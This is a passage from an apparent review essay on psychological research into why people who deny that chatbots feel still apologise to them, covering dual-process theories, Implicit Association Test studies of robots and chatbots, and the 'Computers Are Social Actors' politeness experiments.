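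Some of the students may never have rejected the childhood theory. The students were right about the conflicting statements on evolution only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A student who still believes the old theory has no inner conflict to explain. Biology professors make a better comparison with Maya, because they surely believe that plants are alive. Shtulman and Valcarcel cite work by Goldberg and Thompson-Schill, who found that even biology professors at Yale were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as alive than at classifying animals as alive.

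Shtulman and a colleague later compared 104 younger adults with 48 older ones, whose average age was 65, and concluded that intuitive theories persist more than four decades after people learn the science. In experiments by Shtulman and Young, in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, instruction made students more accurate at judging statements such as "bubbles have weight", but no faster. If Maya's case is similar, a course on how language models work might make her denial firmer without changing her guilt.

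Shtulman and Valcarcel also expected more conflict in fields where people replace their childhood theory late, such as mechanics, than in fields where they replace it early, such as fractions. This would be relevant to Maya, who formed her opinion of chatbots as an adult. The accuracy figures fit the prediction modestly, with a gap of 23 percentage points in the late fields and 19 in the early ones. The times are less clear, because the paper's text gives a longer delay for the late fields, but its field-by-field figures average to a shorter one.

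*Core intuitions about persons co-exist and interfere with acquired Christian beliefs* (Barlev, 2015) used a similar true-or-false task to study beliefs about minds, which are closer to Maya's guilt about a chatbot than beliefs about planets or fractions are. Christians learn that God is never mistaken, for example, but their everyday understanding of persons is that anyone can be. Three experiments found signs that this everyday understanding interferes with the doctrine in believers' minds. So ideas about ordinary minds can intrude on what a person sincerely says about an unusual one. But interference with a true-or-false answer doesn't show that the person feels anything or wants to act.

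### Scientists in a hurry

Shtulman and Valcarcel inferred a conflict from the time people took to answer. Another method is to limit the time and see whether the answers change. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, did this with 80 physical scientists from leading American universities, who judged one-sentence explanations as true or false. Some of these explained a natural phenomenon by a purpose, as in "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Physical scientists reject such explanations, because trees don't do anything for the sake of animals. Half of the scientists had just over three seconds for each sentence, and the others had as long as they liked. The hurried scientists accepted 29% of the purpose-based explanations, compared with 15% for the unhurried ones.

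Hurried people make more mistakes of every kind, so the researchers included sentences with uncontroversial answers, among them correct explanations by purpose, such as why people wear gloves. The scientists remained accurate on these under time pressure, which they would not have done if they were simply being careless. A second study, summarised in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, tested whether scientific training in particular protects people from accepting incorrect explanations by purpose. Humanities academics also accepted more of these when hurried, but they accepted no more overall than the physical scientists did.

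The result supports the corrective model fairly directly, since less time for checking led to more intuitive answers. Even under time pressure, though, the scientists rejected about seven in ten of the explanations. Some may also have read "so that" in a hurry as "with the result that", which would make the sentence about trees true. And because different scientists worked with and without the time limit, the study doesn't show the same person rejecting an explanation and then accepting it.

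### Atheists who dare God to do harm

Pacific Standard's *Emotional Reactions of Atheists May Reveal Echoes of Belief* describes how the Finnish psychologist Marjaana Lindeman and her colleagues measured feelings, which neither of these studies did. They recorded participants' skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating, while the participants read statements aloud. In the first experiment, 16 atheists and 13 religious people read 36 statements. Some dared God to do something terrible to them or to people close to them, some were offensive without mentioning God, and some were neutral. The atheists rated the dares as less unpleasant than the religious participants did, but their skin conductance rose about as much.

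The atheists reacted more strongly to the dares than to the offensive statements, so saying something nasty aloud is evidently not enough to cause this arousal. But a dare also makes a person think of her parents coming to harm, which is upsetting no matter who is supposed to cause it. In a second experiment, 19 atheists therefore also read statements in which they merely wished for such events, and they again reacted more strongly to the dares. So the horrible content can't be the whole explanation, and it mattered that the dares were addressed to God.

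This is the closest of the three cases to Maya's, because it combines a sincere denial with a bodily response to the being whose existence the person denies. It is also the weakest evidence. The groups had only 16 and 13 people, so the failure to find a difference in arousal means little. Skin conductance also rises with any kind of arousal, including excitement and embarrassment as well as fear. The Psychologist suggests that atheists might find the dares stressful because they have religious friends or relatives, or because the wording treats God as real, which contradicts their own view. Having the atheists also dare Zeus to drown their parents would help test the second suggestion. If they sweated then too, the cause would be the act of daring someone they take to be fictional, not some remnant of the religion around them.

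Behavioural evidence supports the same conclusion in at least one other case. Alogna, Bering and colleagues (2019), in *Religious Intuitions and the Nature of "Belief"*, mention that atheists are reluctant to sell their souls. Risen's account fits this reluctance well, since an atheist can think that there is no soul to sell and still prefer not to sign, particularly if the payment is only a couple of dollars.

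### Predictions for AI, and what happened with robots

Kelemen's design would transfer easily to AI. A researcher could recruit people who sincerely deny that chatbots are conscious and ask them to judge sentences such as "An insult can hurt a chatbot". Half would have to answer within three seconds, or while holding a long number in mind, which takes up the attention they need to check their answers. On the corrective model, this half should accept more of the sentences than the other half, and encouraging people to reflect should make them accept fewer. Participants would also judge control sentences such as "A chatbot can digest food", to check that time pressure or distraction wasn't just making them careless.

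Risen can accept these predictions about people's answers, but she would expect their behaviour to differ. After reflecting, people might give answers that match their denial that AI is conscious and still apologise to it.

No experiment seems to have put people under time pressure or mental load while they judged whether a chatbot feels anything. Comșa notes that researchers have done little direct work on what causes people to perceive consciousness in AI. The closest chatbot study, *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024), distinguished "mindful" anthropomorphism, the deliberate attribution of human qualities, from the unreflective "mindless" kind. Giving the chatbot a more personal character had no significant effect on people's mindful scores but did affect their mindless ones, in a way that depended on how the chatbot asked for the donation. A dual-process theorist would expect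 this kind of split, but the scores alone can't show that one kind of attribution was faster or more automatic.

Robots have received more attention. In *Cognitive load affects early processes involved in mentalizing robot behaviour*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022) showed people picture sequences of iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, and had them choose between a mentalistic description of what it was doing, such as "iCub understood that the girl wants the ball", and a mechanical one, such as "iCub tracked the girl's hand movements". In the first of four experiments, 79 participants saw one description and then decided whether to keep it or switch to the other. They switched from the mechanical description to the mentalistic one about 370 milliseconds faster than in the opposite direction.

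In the second experiment, 72 people memorised a pattern of black and white squares before they saw the pictures, and had to recognise it afterwards. They chose mentalistic descriptions about 200 milliseconds faster than mechanical ones when the pattern was complicated, but there was no significant difference when it was simple. The last two experiments varied the timing of the mental load. It had no significant effect while participants were choosing a description, but when they were under load only while viewing the pictures, they again made mentalistic choices faster, by about 400 milliseconds. Spatola and colleagues conclude that people tend to represent the robot's action first in terms of a mind, and need spare attention to represent it mechanically instead.

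The evidence is weak for the main prediction, that people would attribute mental states more often when their minds were busy. In the second and third experiments, load made no significant difference to how often participants chose the mentalistic description. It did in the fourth, but only by about five percentage points, and an analysis that combined speed with choice found no significant effect there. The speed results are also limited because the answer keys in the load experiments didn't work for the first three seconds, which gave participants time to think before they could respond. Wanting and understanding also aren't feelings, so someone can say that a chess program wants to take the queen without believing that it would feel sorry if it lost.

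Spatola and Chaminade (2022), in *Cognitive load increases anthropomorphism of humanoid robot*, report results in the same direction from three experiments in which a humanoid robot appeared to observe participants as they worked. They also found that prompting people to think about *why* the robot was observing them led them to see it in more human terms. This suggests that thinking does not always reduce such attributions, and that its effect depends on the question people are thinking about.

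Rais, Kühnlenz and Kühnlenz tested the idea with a real robot arm in *Effects of Cognitive Load Variation on Anthropomorphism*. Thirty-two people each passed Lego bricks to the arm in two rounds, one while remembering an eight-digit number and one without. In the round with the number, those who reported more mental effort also rated the arm as more sociable and more alive. But the researchers don't report a comparison of average ratings between the two rounds, which is needed to test the prediction. Participants who tend to give high ratings on every questionnaire would produce the same correlation, but it should then have appeared in the other round too, and it didn't.

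Mental load doesn't always affect judgements about minds. In *A Non-Verbal Turing Test*, participants judged from an on-screen partner's eye movements whether a human or a computer was controlling the partner. They relied on whether the eyes responded to their own gaze, and did so equally under mental load.

### When thinking adds a mind

Baker, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, challenge the assumption that people attribute a mind first and take it back later. They argue that people sometimes start with a sharp distinction between living things and machines and soften it as they think. They review earlier work by Levin and colleagues, in which participants predicted how a person, a robot and a computer would behave. Participants who answered quickly distinguished more sharply between human and machine than those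 who took longer, the opposite of what that assumption implies. However, participants weren't assigned to answer quickly or slowly, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

Baker's team ran two online experiments, with 122 and 115 participants, using a 34-second video in which a small robot turns up holding a woman's lost keys. Participants rated whether the robot had various mental capacities, including consciousness and emotions, and how much conflict or uncertainty they had felt. Those who reported more conflict attributed more of a mind to the robot. But the average rating in the first experiment was only 2.45 out of 7, so unsure participants who chose answers nearer the middle of both scales would produce the same correlation. In the second experiment, conflict during the experiment predicted participants' ratings, but their general sense of conflict over the preceding weeks didn't.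 This makes a habit of choosing high numbers a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule out uncertainty about the task itself.

In another study by Levin's group, people worked beside a robot that couldn't perceive its surroundings, and those who felt more conflict attributed *less* intention to computers. So reflection may lower attributions when it draws attention to what a machine can't do, and raise them when the machine has just done something puzzling. Chatbots can give people reasons for either response. In a small Korean study that Comșa describes, participants who read chatbot conversations judged the chatbot more likely to be conscious when it used emotional language or reflected on its own thinking, and less likely when it displayed knowledge. A person who thinks hard about Maya's chatbot might dwell on its training, or might reread "I understand why you're fed up with me" and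 start to wonder whether it is conscious.

Baker and colleagues collected their data in 2016, before most people had talked with a machine that could answer sensibly. They doubt that people's basic reasoning about agents has changed since. That assumption seems less safe for chatbots than for robot vacuum cleaners, because a chatbot user now has hundreds of exchanges from which to form new first impressions.

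### Are there two kinds of process?

Critics also object to the corrective model in general. Wim De Neys and his colleagues have found that people who give the intuitive answer to a reasoning problem often show signs of sensing that something is wrong, such as lower confidence. Thompson points out that this challenges the usual account of timing, because people shouldn't sense a conflict with a correct answer they haven't yet worked out. De Neys has also asked people for an immediate answer, under a tight deadline and a mental load, and then let them reconsider. Those who ended up with the correct answer had often given it the first time, so the answer usually credited to deliberation can be intuitive.

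Maya's denial may be like this. She has thought about chatbots before, and "it feels nothing" probably comes to her as quickly as the name of her street. Her guilt and her denial would then be two competing fast responses. This would be consistent with Levin's quick responders, who separated humans from machines so sharply. The denial might easily override the guilt in a software engineer, but might not in someone who had talked to a companion app every night for a year.

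In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh criticize the classification itself. Dual-process theorists often describe one type of process as unconscious, unintentional, effortless and uncontrollable, and the other as conscious, intentional, effortful and controllable. Melnikoff and Bargh argue that nobody has shown that these features go together, and that many familiar processes mix them. A skilled typist intends to write a word but makes little effort to find the keys. Neither Maya's guilt nor her apology fits neatly into either type. Her guilt is unintentional, but she is fully conscious of it, and it depends on her understanding a complicated sentence. She types her apology on purpose and could stop halfway.

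Evans and Stanovich had already stopped treating most of the listed features as defining. They define Type 2 processes as those that need working memory, the limited capacity to hold and manipulate information, and Type 1 processes as those that don't. Type 1 processes are then often fast and unconscious, but they don't have to be. This narrower theory avoids the objection about mixed features, and it still implies that a memory task should interfere with Type 2 processes more than Type 1 processes. But a researcher using it can no longer infer from the speed of Maya's apology that she wasn't thinking.

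Risen's main point requires even fewer assumptions. People can notice that a response conflicts with their judgement and let it stand, whether the two come from different kinds of process or the same kind, and whichever came first. If Maya had first thought "it's only a program" and felt guilty a moment later, she could still have apologised with that thought in mind.

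## Implicit attitudes and reaction-time studies of robots and chatbots

Dual-process theorists explain why Maya feels guilty on a particular evening. Researchers who study implicit attitudes look for a lasting attitude, which she would have even in a week when she didn't open the chatbot. Her guilt would then be one sign of an attitude that conflicts with her denial, and how fast she sorts words might be another.

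The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* explains that "implicit" can describe a test or a state of mind. An implicit test gives people little chance to introspect and report, or to pick the answer that makes them look good. But it may still detect an opinion they would happily state, so a score alone isn't evidence of a hidden attitude.

### Association, belief or something patchier

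Theorists have most often treated implicit attitudes as associations. On this view, described in *Implicit Bias* (2018), ideas and feelings form a network, and activating one activates its neighbours. People usually learn the links through repeated exposure. Like the merely associative aliefs in Mandelbaum's dilemma, these links can't be true or false.

Maya has read thousands of replies in which her chatbot said it was "happy to help" or "sorry for the confusion". If the associative view is right, these replies have only led her to associate chatbots with feelings, and her only opinion on the matter is that chatbots feel nothing.

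Mandelbaum (2014), in *Attitude, Inference, Association*, derives a test from this view. If implicit biases are associations, people should lose them through counterconditioning (pairing the object with something opposite) or extinction (repeatedly presenting the object without what it is usually paired with), and rational argument should have no effect. Mandelbaum thinks information and argument do sometimes change implicit biases. He concludes, much as he does about aliefs, that these biases are unconscious beliefs, which the person would reject if asked. On this account, Maya believes both that the chatbot can be hurt and that it can't, but knows about only one of these beliefs.

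The philosopher Neil Levy takes a position between these two in *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*. He agrees with Mandelbaum that people sometimes move from one implicit state to another in ways that resemble inference, which associations alone can't explain. But he argues that implicit attitudes, unlike beliefs, don't affect behaviour in systematic and predictable ways. He calls them patchy endorsements, which have the structure of a claim but which people use in only some inferences and revise in response to only some evidence. This describes Maya rather well, since she treats "it can be hurt" as true when she apologises, but not when she leaves the chatbot mid-conversation without a goodbye. A defender of association could reply that an abandoned chat window contains nothing to trigger the association.

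To separate the three views, researchers could measure the implicit attitudes of many people like Maya before and after different treatments. Some participants would watch a stream of images that paired chatbots with words such as "numb". Others would read either a good or a bad argument that chatbots feel nothing. A third group would learn a relevant fact, such as that their chatbot runs on the same model as a spreadsheet tool they have never felt sorry for. If implicit attitudes are associations, the images should change them, and the good argument should have no more effect than the bad one. If they are beliefs, the good argument should have more effect, and people who learn about the spreadsheet tool should infer that their chatbot feels nothing either. Levy would expect some arguments and facts to change implicit attitudes and others to have no effect.

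The two arguments would have to use much the same words, because a text that keeps calling chatbots numb and empty also repeatedly pairs chatbots with those words. Even a clear effect of argument would not show that Mandelbaum is right. Byrd (2019), in *What we can and can't infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments*, argues that if such treatments work, the associative view and its recent rival are both false, so association and other processes may interact. That seems right, given that Olson and Fazio changed people's automatic responses to race with pairings that nobody noticed.

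Levy's view has the opposite weakness, because almost any mixed result would fit it. He would need to predict which inferences people like Maya will draw. Mandelbaum can also reply that people often miss obvious consequences of their ordinary beliefs, so patchiness alone doesn't show that a state isn't a belief. Nobody seems to have run these comparisons on attitudes to AI. Existing studies address the more basic question of whether indirect measures show anything that self-reports don't.

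### How the IAT produces a score

Most of these studies use the Implicit Association Test. A version comparing chatbots with pocket calculators, for example, would show participants pictures and words one at a time, and they would sort each to the left or right by pressing "e" or "i" as fast as they could. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard test's seven blocks in detail.

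Maya spends the first block sorting 20 pictures, with chatbots on the left and calculators on the right. In the second she sorts 20 words, with feeling words such as "joyful" on the left and unfeeling words such as "numb" on the right. The third and fourth blocks, of 20 and 40 trials, combine the tasks, so that chatbots share one key with feeling words and calculators share the other with unfeeling words. In the fifth she practises sorting the pictures with the sides swapped. In the last two, again of 20 and 40 trials, chatbots share a key with unfeeling words. If Maya associates chatbots with feeling, she should be faster when chatbots and feeling words share a key.

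Maya's score, called D, is the difference between her average response times under the two arrangements, divided by the standard deviation of all her individual times, which measures how much they vary. The table gives invented results for Maya on this test and on a second one that compares chatbots with people.

| | Chatbots and calculators | Chatbots and people |
|---|---|---|
| Average time when chatbots share a key with feeling words | 700 ms | 950 ms |
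| Average time when chatbots share a key with unfeeling words | 820 ms | 740 ms |
| Standard deviation of all these times | 300 ms | 350 ms |
| D | (820 − 700) / 300 = 0.40 | (740 − 950) / 350 = −0.60 |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes people of different speeds comparable. Someone whose responses were twice as slow and twice as variable as Maya's, with a gap of 240 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 600, would also score 0.40. D ranges from −2 to 2. A person would reach one of these limits if she took exactly 700 milliseconds every time under one arrangement and exactly 900 under the other, since the standard deviation would then be 100. Diana and colleagues treat scores of about 0.15 as slight, 0.35 as moderate and 0.65 as strong. They discard responses faster than 400 milliseconds or slower than ten seconds.

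Maya's two scores are consistent, despite their opposite signs, because she associates chatbots with feeling more than she does calculators and less than she does people. Neither score shows whether she thinks a chatbot feels anything at all, since a person could easily produce both scores while being certain that it does or certain that it doesn't.

Some versions of the test leave out the comparison category. Yamaguchi used one with robot faces to study why nearly human faces can be unpleasant to look at. Without the calculators, Maya's score would no longer depend on what she thinks of them, but it would still measure an association. A philosopher who spends her career arguing that chatbots don't feel might sort "chatbot" and "feel" together very quickly because she has so often written them in the same sentence.

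### Robots with and without eyes

*Mind the Machines* (Li, Terfurth and colleagues, 2022) adapts the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to mind perception, the judgement that something has particular mental capacities. The test pairs pictures of humans and humanoid robots with words for high or low agency, such as planning and acting, and for high or low experience, meaning feeling and sensing. But almost everyone would say that humans feel more than robots do, so being quick to pair humans with feeling would hardly reveal a conflict between implicit and stated attitudes.

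*The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 2026 study in which Jari Hietanen, Samuli Linnunsalo and Dennis Küster compared robots with and without eyes. They used an AI image generator to make 48 realistic pictures of humanoid robots, and made one version of each robot with eyes and one without. In the first experiment, 200 adults each saw 24 pictures and rated the robots from one to nine on four questions, such as whether the robot could experience fear. They gave robots with eyes higher ratings for both agency and experience, and the difference was larger for robots with childlike bodies.

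The second experiment used the IAT with 100 new participants. Fifty-one sorted the pictures along with agency words such as "planful" and "mindless", and the other 49 with experience words such as "emotional" and "unfeeling". Both groups were quicker when robots with eyes shared a key with the words for more of a mind, so reaction times agreed with ratings. If anything, this is evidence against discordance, but it is weak because different people supplied the two kinds of data. The test also measured the difference that eyes make, so someone who rated every robot as low as possible for fear could still be quicker to pair "emotional" with the one that had eyes.

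Tampere University's *Eyes affect our perception of a humanoid robot's mind* (2025) presents the IAT result as a sign that eyes affect mind perception at an early, preconscious stage. The test can't show that, because participants in an IAT see the pictures clearly, know which categories they are sorting, and typically take more than half a second to respond. The difference in speed also has more ordinary explanations. People may match eyeless robots with "unfeeling" and "mindless" because the robots lack something and the words describe a lack. They may also prefer faces with eyes and find "emotional" a nicer word than "unfeeling". The test also used the word "sensitive", which can describe any robot with a good touch sensor. *Studying mind perception in social robotics implicitly* argues that researchers need to test their words before using them in such tasks, and reports a study in which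 274 people rated forty mental capacities for that purpose.

Hietanen's team came close to addressing the question that matters for Maya when they asked participants how sceptical they were that robots could ever be truly conscious. If firm sceptics had paired eyes with feeling as quickly as everyone else, their automatic responses would at least have been out of step with their opinions. Dolan reports that enthusiasm for new technology made a difference to the scores for experience, but gives no result for scepticism.

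People also respond to cues other than eyes, which matters for applying this research to chatbots. *Robots are always social* (2019) used an adapted IAT to test whether people automatically read social meaning into the movements of a robot made of a ball rolling on a dome. In earlier work by the same team, people had consistently described the robot's small movements as friendly or unfriendly.

*Real-World Implicit Association Task for Studying Mind Perception* (Pekçetin, Evsen and colleagues, 2024) replaced pictures with live performances. Fifty-five people sat in front of a transparent screen and watched either a Pepper robot or a human actor perform short actions, such as waving or pretending to drive. After six seconds the screen turned opaque, and they clicked on "High Experience" or "Low Experience" to show how much capacity for experience the action required. They chose "high" less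 often for the robot than for the human, but they took longer to respond to the robot, and their mouse strayed further from a straight path, which researchers treat as a sign of hesitation.

This looks a little like Maya at the delete button, since people gave the robot the lower answer but hesitated. However, the team analysed answers and hesitation separately, so the hesitation may have come mostly from people who chose "high". An unfamiliar question about a robot would also slow people down. The agency results also suggest that participants weren't simply reporting what they thought the robot could do, because they chose "high" more often for the robot than for the human. Pekçetin and colleagues suspect that people expected little of the robot and were impressed.

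### Two measures of the same people

To find discordance, researchers need explicit and implicit measures from each participant. Diana and colleagues collected both from 158 Dutch and 162 Japanese participants. Participants filled in the Negative Attitude Towards Robots Scale, a 14-item questionnaire with statements such as "I would feel nervous operating a robot in front of other people". They then took two IATs, one comparing humans with robots and the other comparing humans with computer-drawn avatars. Both tests used good and bad words, so they measured liking and not whether participants thought robots feel.

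Both national groups showed a slight automatic preference for humans, with average scores of 0.26 and 0.27 on the robot test in the study's two experiments. Dutch participants who answered the questionnaire more negatively also tended to show a stronger preference for humans. The correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.31, so even the strongest accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in scores. Among Japanese participants, the correlations were close to zero. Scores on the avatar test were unrelated to questionnaire answers in both countries.

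A low correlation between two measures of attitudes to robots doesn't show that people's automatic responses conflict with their opinions. A correlation shows whether the measures rank people in the same order, whereas discordance depends on whether one person's two attitudes are compatible. A Japanese participant who would gladly chat with a robot but still prefers human faces, for example, has compatible attitudes. The correlation can be zero in a group where everyone likes robots on both measures, if those who like them most on one aren't those who like them most on the other. If instead everyone speaks coldly of robots but responds warmly to them, every person's attitudes conflict, yet the correlation can be perfect because the people who speak least coldly also respond most warmly.

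Wullenkord and Eyssel (2022), in *Diversity Training With Robots*, also took implicit and explicit measures from the same people. Unlike Diana and colleagues, they included a questionnaire about minds. Their 55 participants, mostly German students, wrote a short story about a day in the life of NAO, a small humanoid robot. Some had to take the robot's perspective, some to avoid stereotypes, and the rest had no special instructions. Before and after writing, everyone took an IAT that paired silhouettes of humans and robots with pleasant and unpleasant words. None of the instructions changed the IAT scores significantly.

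The IAT taken before the story was not significantly correlated with any of the questionnaires. The IAT taken afterwards was correlated only with ratings of how much of a mind robots have (−0.36 and −0.33). People with a stronger automatic preference for humans rated robots as having less of a mind, so the implicit and explicit measures agreed. These correlations may be due to chance, since the study compared two IATs with six questionnaires that each participant filled in twice.

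### How far to trust a single score

The missing correlations could be due to the IAT's low reliability rather than a divided mind. Wullenkord and Eyssel report how well each measure's parts agreed with one another, where 1 is perfect agreement. The questionnaires about robots scored between 0.72 and 0.95. The IAT scored only 0.61 before the story and 0.59 after it, so they advise caution about their IAT results. Participants' two IAT scores correlated better, at 0.73, but participants took both tests in a single session, with only the other tasks in between.

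Unreliable measures make correlations look weaker than they are. The observed correlation between two measures is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If an IAT has a reliability of 0.6 and a questionnaire 0.8, that factor is about 0.69, so a true correlation of 0.35 would appear as about 0.24. In a group of 55, a correlation must reach about 0.27 to be statistically significant. Wullenkord and Eyssel could therefore have missed a modest correlation between automatic responses and opinions.

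The problem is worse for anyone who wants to learn about one person. Scores on Diana's robot test had a standard deviation of roughly 0.32. If a test with that spread has a reliability of 0.6, the typical error in one person's score is about 0.2, and a reasonable margin is twice that. Maya's 0.40 on the calculator test could then reflect anything from no association to a strong one. Errors like this average out over a hundred people, so Hietanen's team could detect the effect of eyes without being able to say much about any single participant. (Whether such scores predict what people do is a further question.)

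### Explaining a white lie

How people explain a machine's behaviour can also reveal how they think of it. The communication researcher Jaime Banks adapted five tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want, to see whether people apply that ability to robots. According to Finkel and Krämer's summary of her results in *The robotic mentalist* (2022), people may reason implicitly about robots' minds much as they do about human ones, and most of the difference appears when they explicitly decide whether a robot has a mind. We would expect this pattern if many people were like Maya. But it is a pattern in averages, and the people who explained a robot's behaviour in mental terms might be the same ones who would say it has a mind.

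Lee and Hahn (2024), in *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots*, used one of Banks's tests with a chatbot. Their 137 Korean participants first told a scripted chatbot named Allen about a stressful event involving another person. They then rated Allen's ability to think, act, and feel pain and fear on a scale from one to seven. Next, they read a cartoon in which someone gives Allen a present that isn't the one it wanted, but Allen says that it likes the gift. Participants wrote down why Allen said so. Two raters coded whether each explanation mentioned a mental state, such as not wanting to hurt the giver's feelings, or something else, such as the algorithm. The raters agreed well (kappa = 0.86).

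Eighty-three people mentioned a mental state. Lee and Hahn don't report how many of them had denied Allen a mind in their ratings, but a minimum can be calculated from their other figures. They counted people as explicitly perceiving a mind if their average rating was above 3, and they report 82 people in this group and 55 outside it. These numbers seem to be swapped. The explicit group rated the effectiveness of Allen's messages at 5.1 on average, the others rated it at 3.9, and the overall average was 4.4. The overall average would be 4.6 if the explicit group had 82 members, but 4.4 if it had 55. The degrees of freedom reported for this comparison also fit only the swapped numbers. The printed numbers give a minimum of one, but if the explicit group had 55 members, then at least 28 of the 83 people who mentioned a mental state were outside it, which is a fifth of the whole sample.

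Some people rated Allen as having little or no mind but explained its behaviour by what it thought or wanted. No other chatbot or robot study discussed here comes as close to finding discordance within individuals. Still, their case is very different from Maya's. An average of 3 on a seven-point scale can mean mild disagreement rather than firm denial, and two of the four ratings concerned thinking and acting, which a person can grant to a machine without granting it experience.

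A bigger problem is that the cartoon tells readers Allen had wanted a different gift, so a reader who explains the white lie by what Allen wanted is only following the story. In Wullenkord and Eyssel's study, 22 of the 55 stories gave NAO emotions, and one included the sentence "Robi is sad". Its writer was doing what the researchers asked, so the sentence by itself doesn't show that she had an implicit attitude at odds with her opinions. Participants in the cartoon study also had as long as they liked to write their explanations. The measure is implicit only because it doesn't ask directly whether Allen has a mind.

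For some participants, Allen added sympathetic remarks to its questions. People whose explanations mentioned no mental state rated Allen's messages as less effective when it offered sympathy (3.2) than when it only asked questions (4.6). People whose explanations did mention one gave the messages 4.5 either way. The explicit ratings of Allen's mind showed no such interaction with sympathy. Sympathy may annoy people who think of an algorithm when they read it. But participants wrote their explanations afterwards, so those annoyed by the sympathy may instead have been less willing to explain Allen's behaviour charitably.

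Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study, *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, in which 1,101 people talked for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. One version often claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship with the user, and the other rarely did. Participants then rated how human-like the chatbot was and described it in a short paragraph. A language model used the wording around each mention of the chatbot to estimate whether a human pronoun such as "she" would fit better than "it".

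Both measures moved in the same direction. The more human-like version scored 4 out of 5 on the questionnaire and the other 3.25. In the typical description of the more human-like version, a human pronoun was about four times as likely to fit as a non-human one, compared with three times for the other. Each participant supplied both measures, but Ibrahim and colleagues compare the two groups and don't report whether any participant's description conflicted with their rating. The pronoun score will also count some descriptions as humanising even when a convinced sceptic writes them. For example, "It listened to me and gave me advice" fairly describes what a chatbot does, but its verbs usually have people as their subjects.

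### What the measures leave out

Peters's remark that research on attributing consciousness to AI has relied exclusively on self-report is nearly correct. The clearest exception is the study of robots' eyes. The study's rating questions covered consciousness as well as emotions, and its IAT included words for feeling, according to heise online's *People are more likely to attribute consciousness to robots with eyes*. The two chatbot studies also used indirect measures, but these concerned mental states in general and human-likeness. Nobody seems to have published a reaction-time test of whether people associate chatbots with feeling.

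It would be hard to show that such a test worked. Dacey and Coane (2023), in *Implicit measures of anthropomorphism*, discuss an experiment in which people played a game with a robot called Robovie. Afterwards they saw a picture of Robovie or another robot, then classified a silhouette as a human or an object. As the researchers had predicted, seeing Robovie made human silhouettes easier to classify. The researchers also tried to change people's automatic responses and stated opinions separately, by varying how emotional Robovie seemed and how motivated people were to answer carefully, but they couldn't change one without the other. Either the two are harder to separate than Maya's case suggests, or the silhouette task didn't measure what the researchers hoped. They couldn't tell which, because there was no established implicit measure of anthropomorphism to check the task against.

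Dacey and Coane make two criticisms of research on anthropomorphism. The first is that questionnaires can't detect its automatic part, a problem indirect measures are meant to fix. The second is that questionnaires and most indirect measures test only whether people attribute some human trait, though people can also attribute the wrong state. For example, most people are right that a chimpanzee baring its teeth in a wide grin has feelings, but they think it is happy when it is usually frightened or submissive.

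Dacey and Coane studied this kind of error by showing people pictures of animals that looked happy or sad and then having them classify a word as positive or negative. Their first experiment had 90 younger and 87 older adults. People made more mistakes when the word clashed with the animal's apparent mood, but their response times showed no consistent effect, so measuring only speed would have missed this effect.

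Maya's guilt depends on a reading of the same kind. She reads the chatbot's mild reply as coming from someone who is hurt. If she had read it as coming from someone bored, she would probably not have felt guilty, although boredom is also a feeling. An IAT that paired chatbots with feeling words could give her the same score in both cases.

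## Experiments on how people treat machines

Sorting tasks can reveal what people associate with machines, but researchers can also directly observe behaviour like Maya's apologies and hesitation. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University ran a long series of experiments and concluded that people apply the same social rules to computers as to one another. They called this the "Computers Are Social Actors" (CASA) paradigm. Later researchers retested its most famous result, and others studied how people respond to robots that plead to stay switched on or appear to be in pain. Few of these researchers asked participants whether they thought the machine could feel, so most of the experiments can't show whether people who deny that it can, as Maya does, still respond this way.

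### The politeness experiments

Most people soften a judgement when the person they are judging asks for it. Reeves and Nass (1996) give the example of a reader who is phoned and asked what she thought of their book. She would probably say it was fine if one of them rang, but might be less positive if somebody else did. Nass wanted to know whether people would also soften their judgement of a computer when that computer asked for it.

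Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, tested this on 30 Stanford undergraduates. A computer showed each student 20 facts about American culture, such as the percentage of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and then gave them a 12-question test. It marked everyone right on the same eight questions and praised its own teaching, so that students would know what a polite answer was. It had no face or voice, and called itself "this computer" rather than "I". The students then rated the session on adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly", ten of them on the same computer, ten on an identical one elsewhere, and ten on paper.

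Students who stayed at the same computer gave it an average score of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who moved to the other one. Answers from those who stayed also varied less. The researchers took this as a sign of white lies, since honest opinions tend to differ more. Students who answered on paper also gave lower ratings, and the pattern was the same when the computer spoke.

Nass later wrote that he had chosen experienced users, who would not think it reasonable to be polite to a computer, and that people in these experiments adamantly denied having responded socially. The students were denying something about their own behaviour, whereas Maya knows she apologised to the chatbot and her denial is about the chatbot itself. A student who said she hadn't been polite might also have been right, because the evidence of politeness is a difference between groups of ten and doesn't show which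 individuals were polite.

In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) write that people can behave as if computers deserved human treatment while knowing that computers don't. That would be close to discordance, but they assert that people know this and don't measure it. They also distinguish these social responses from anthropomorphising, such as yelling at a car, which they describe as brief, conscious and specific to the individual. By that standard, Maya's guilt is more like yelling at a car than like the students' politeness, because it passes quickly, she notices it, and her colleague may never feel it.

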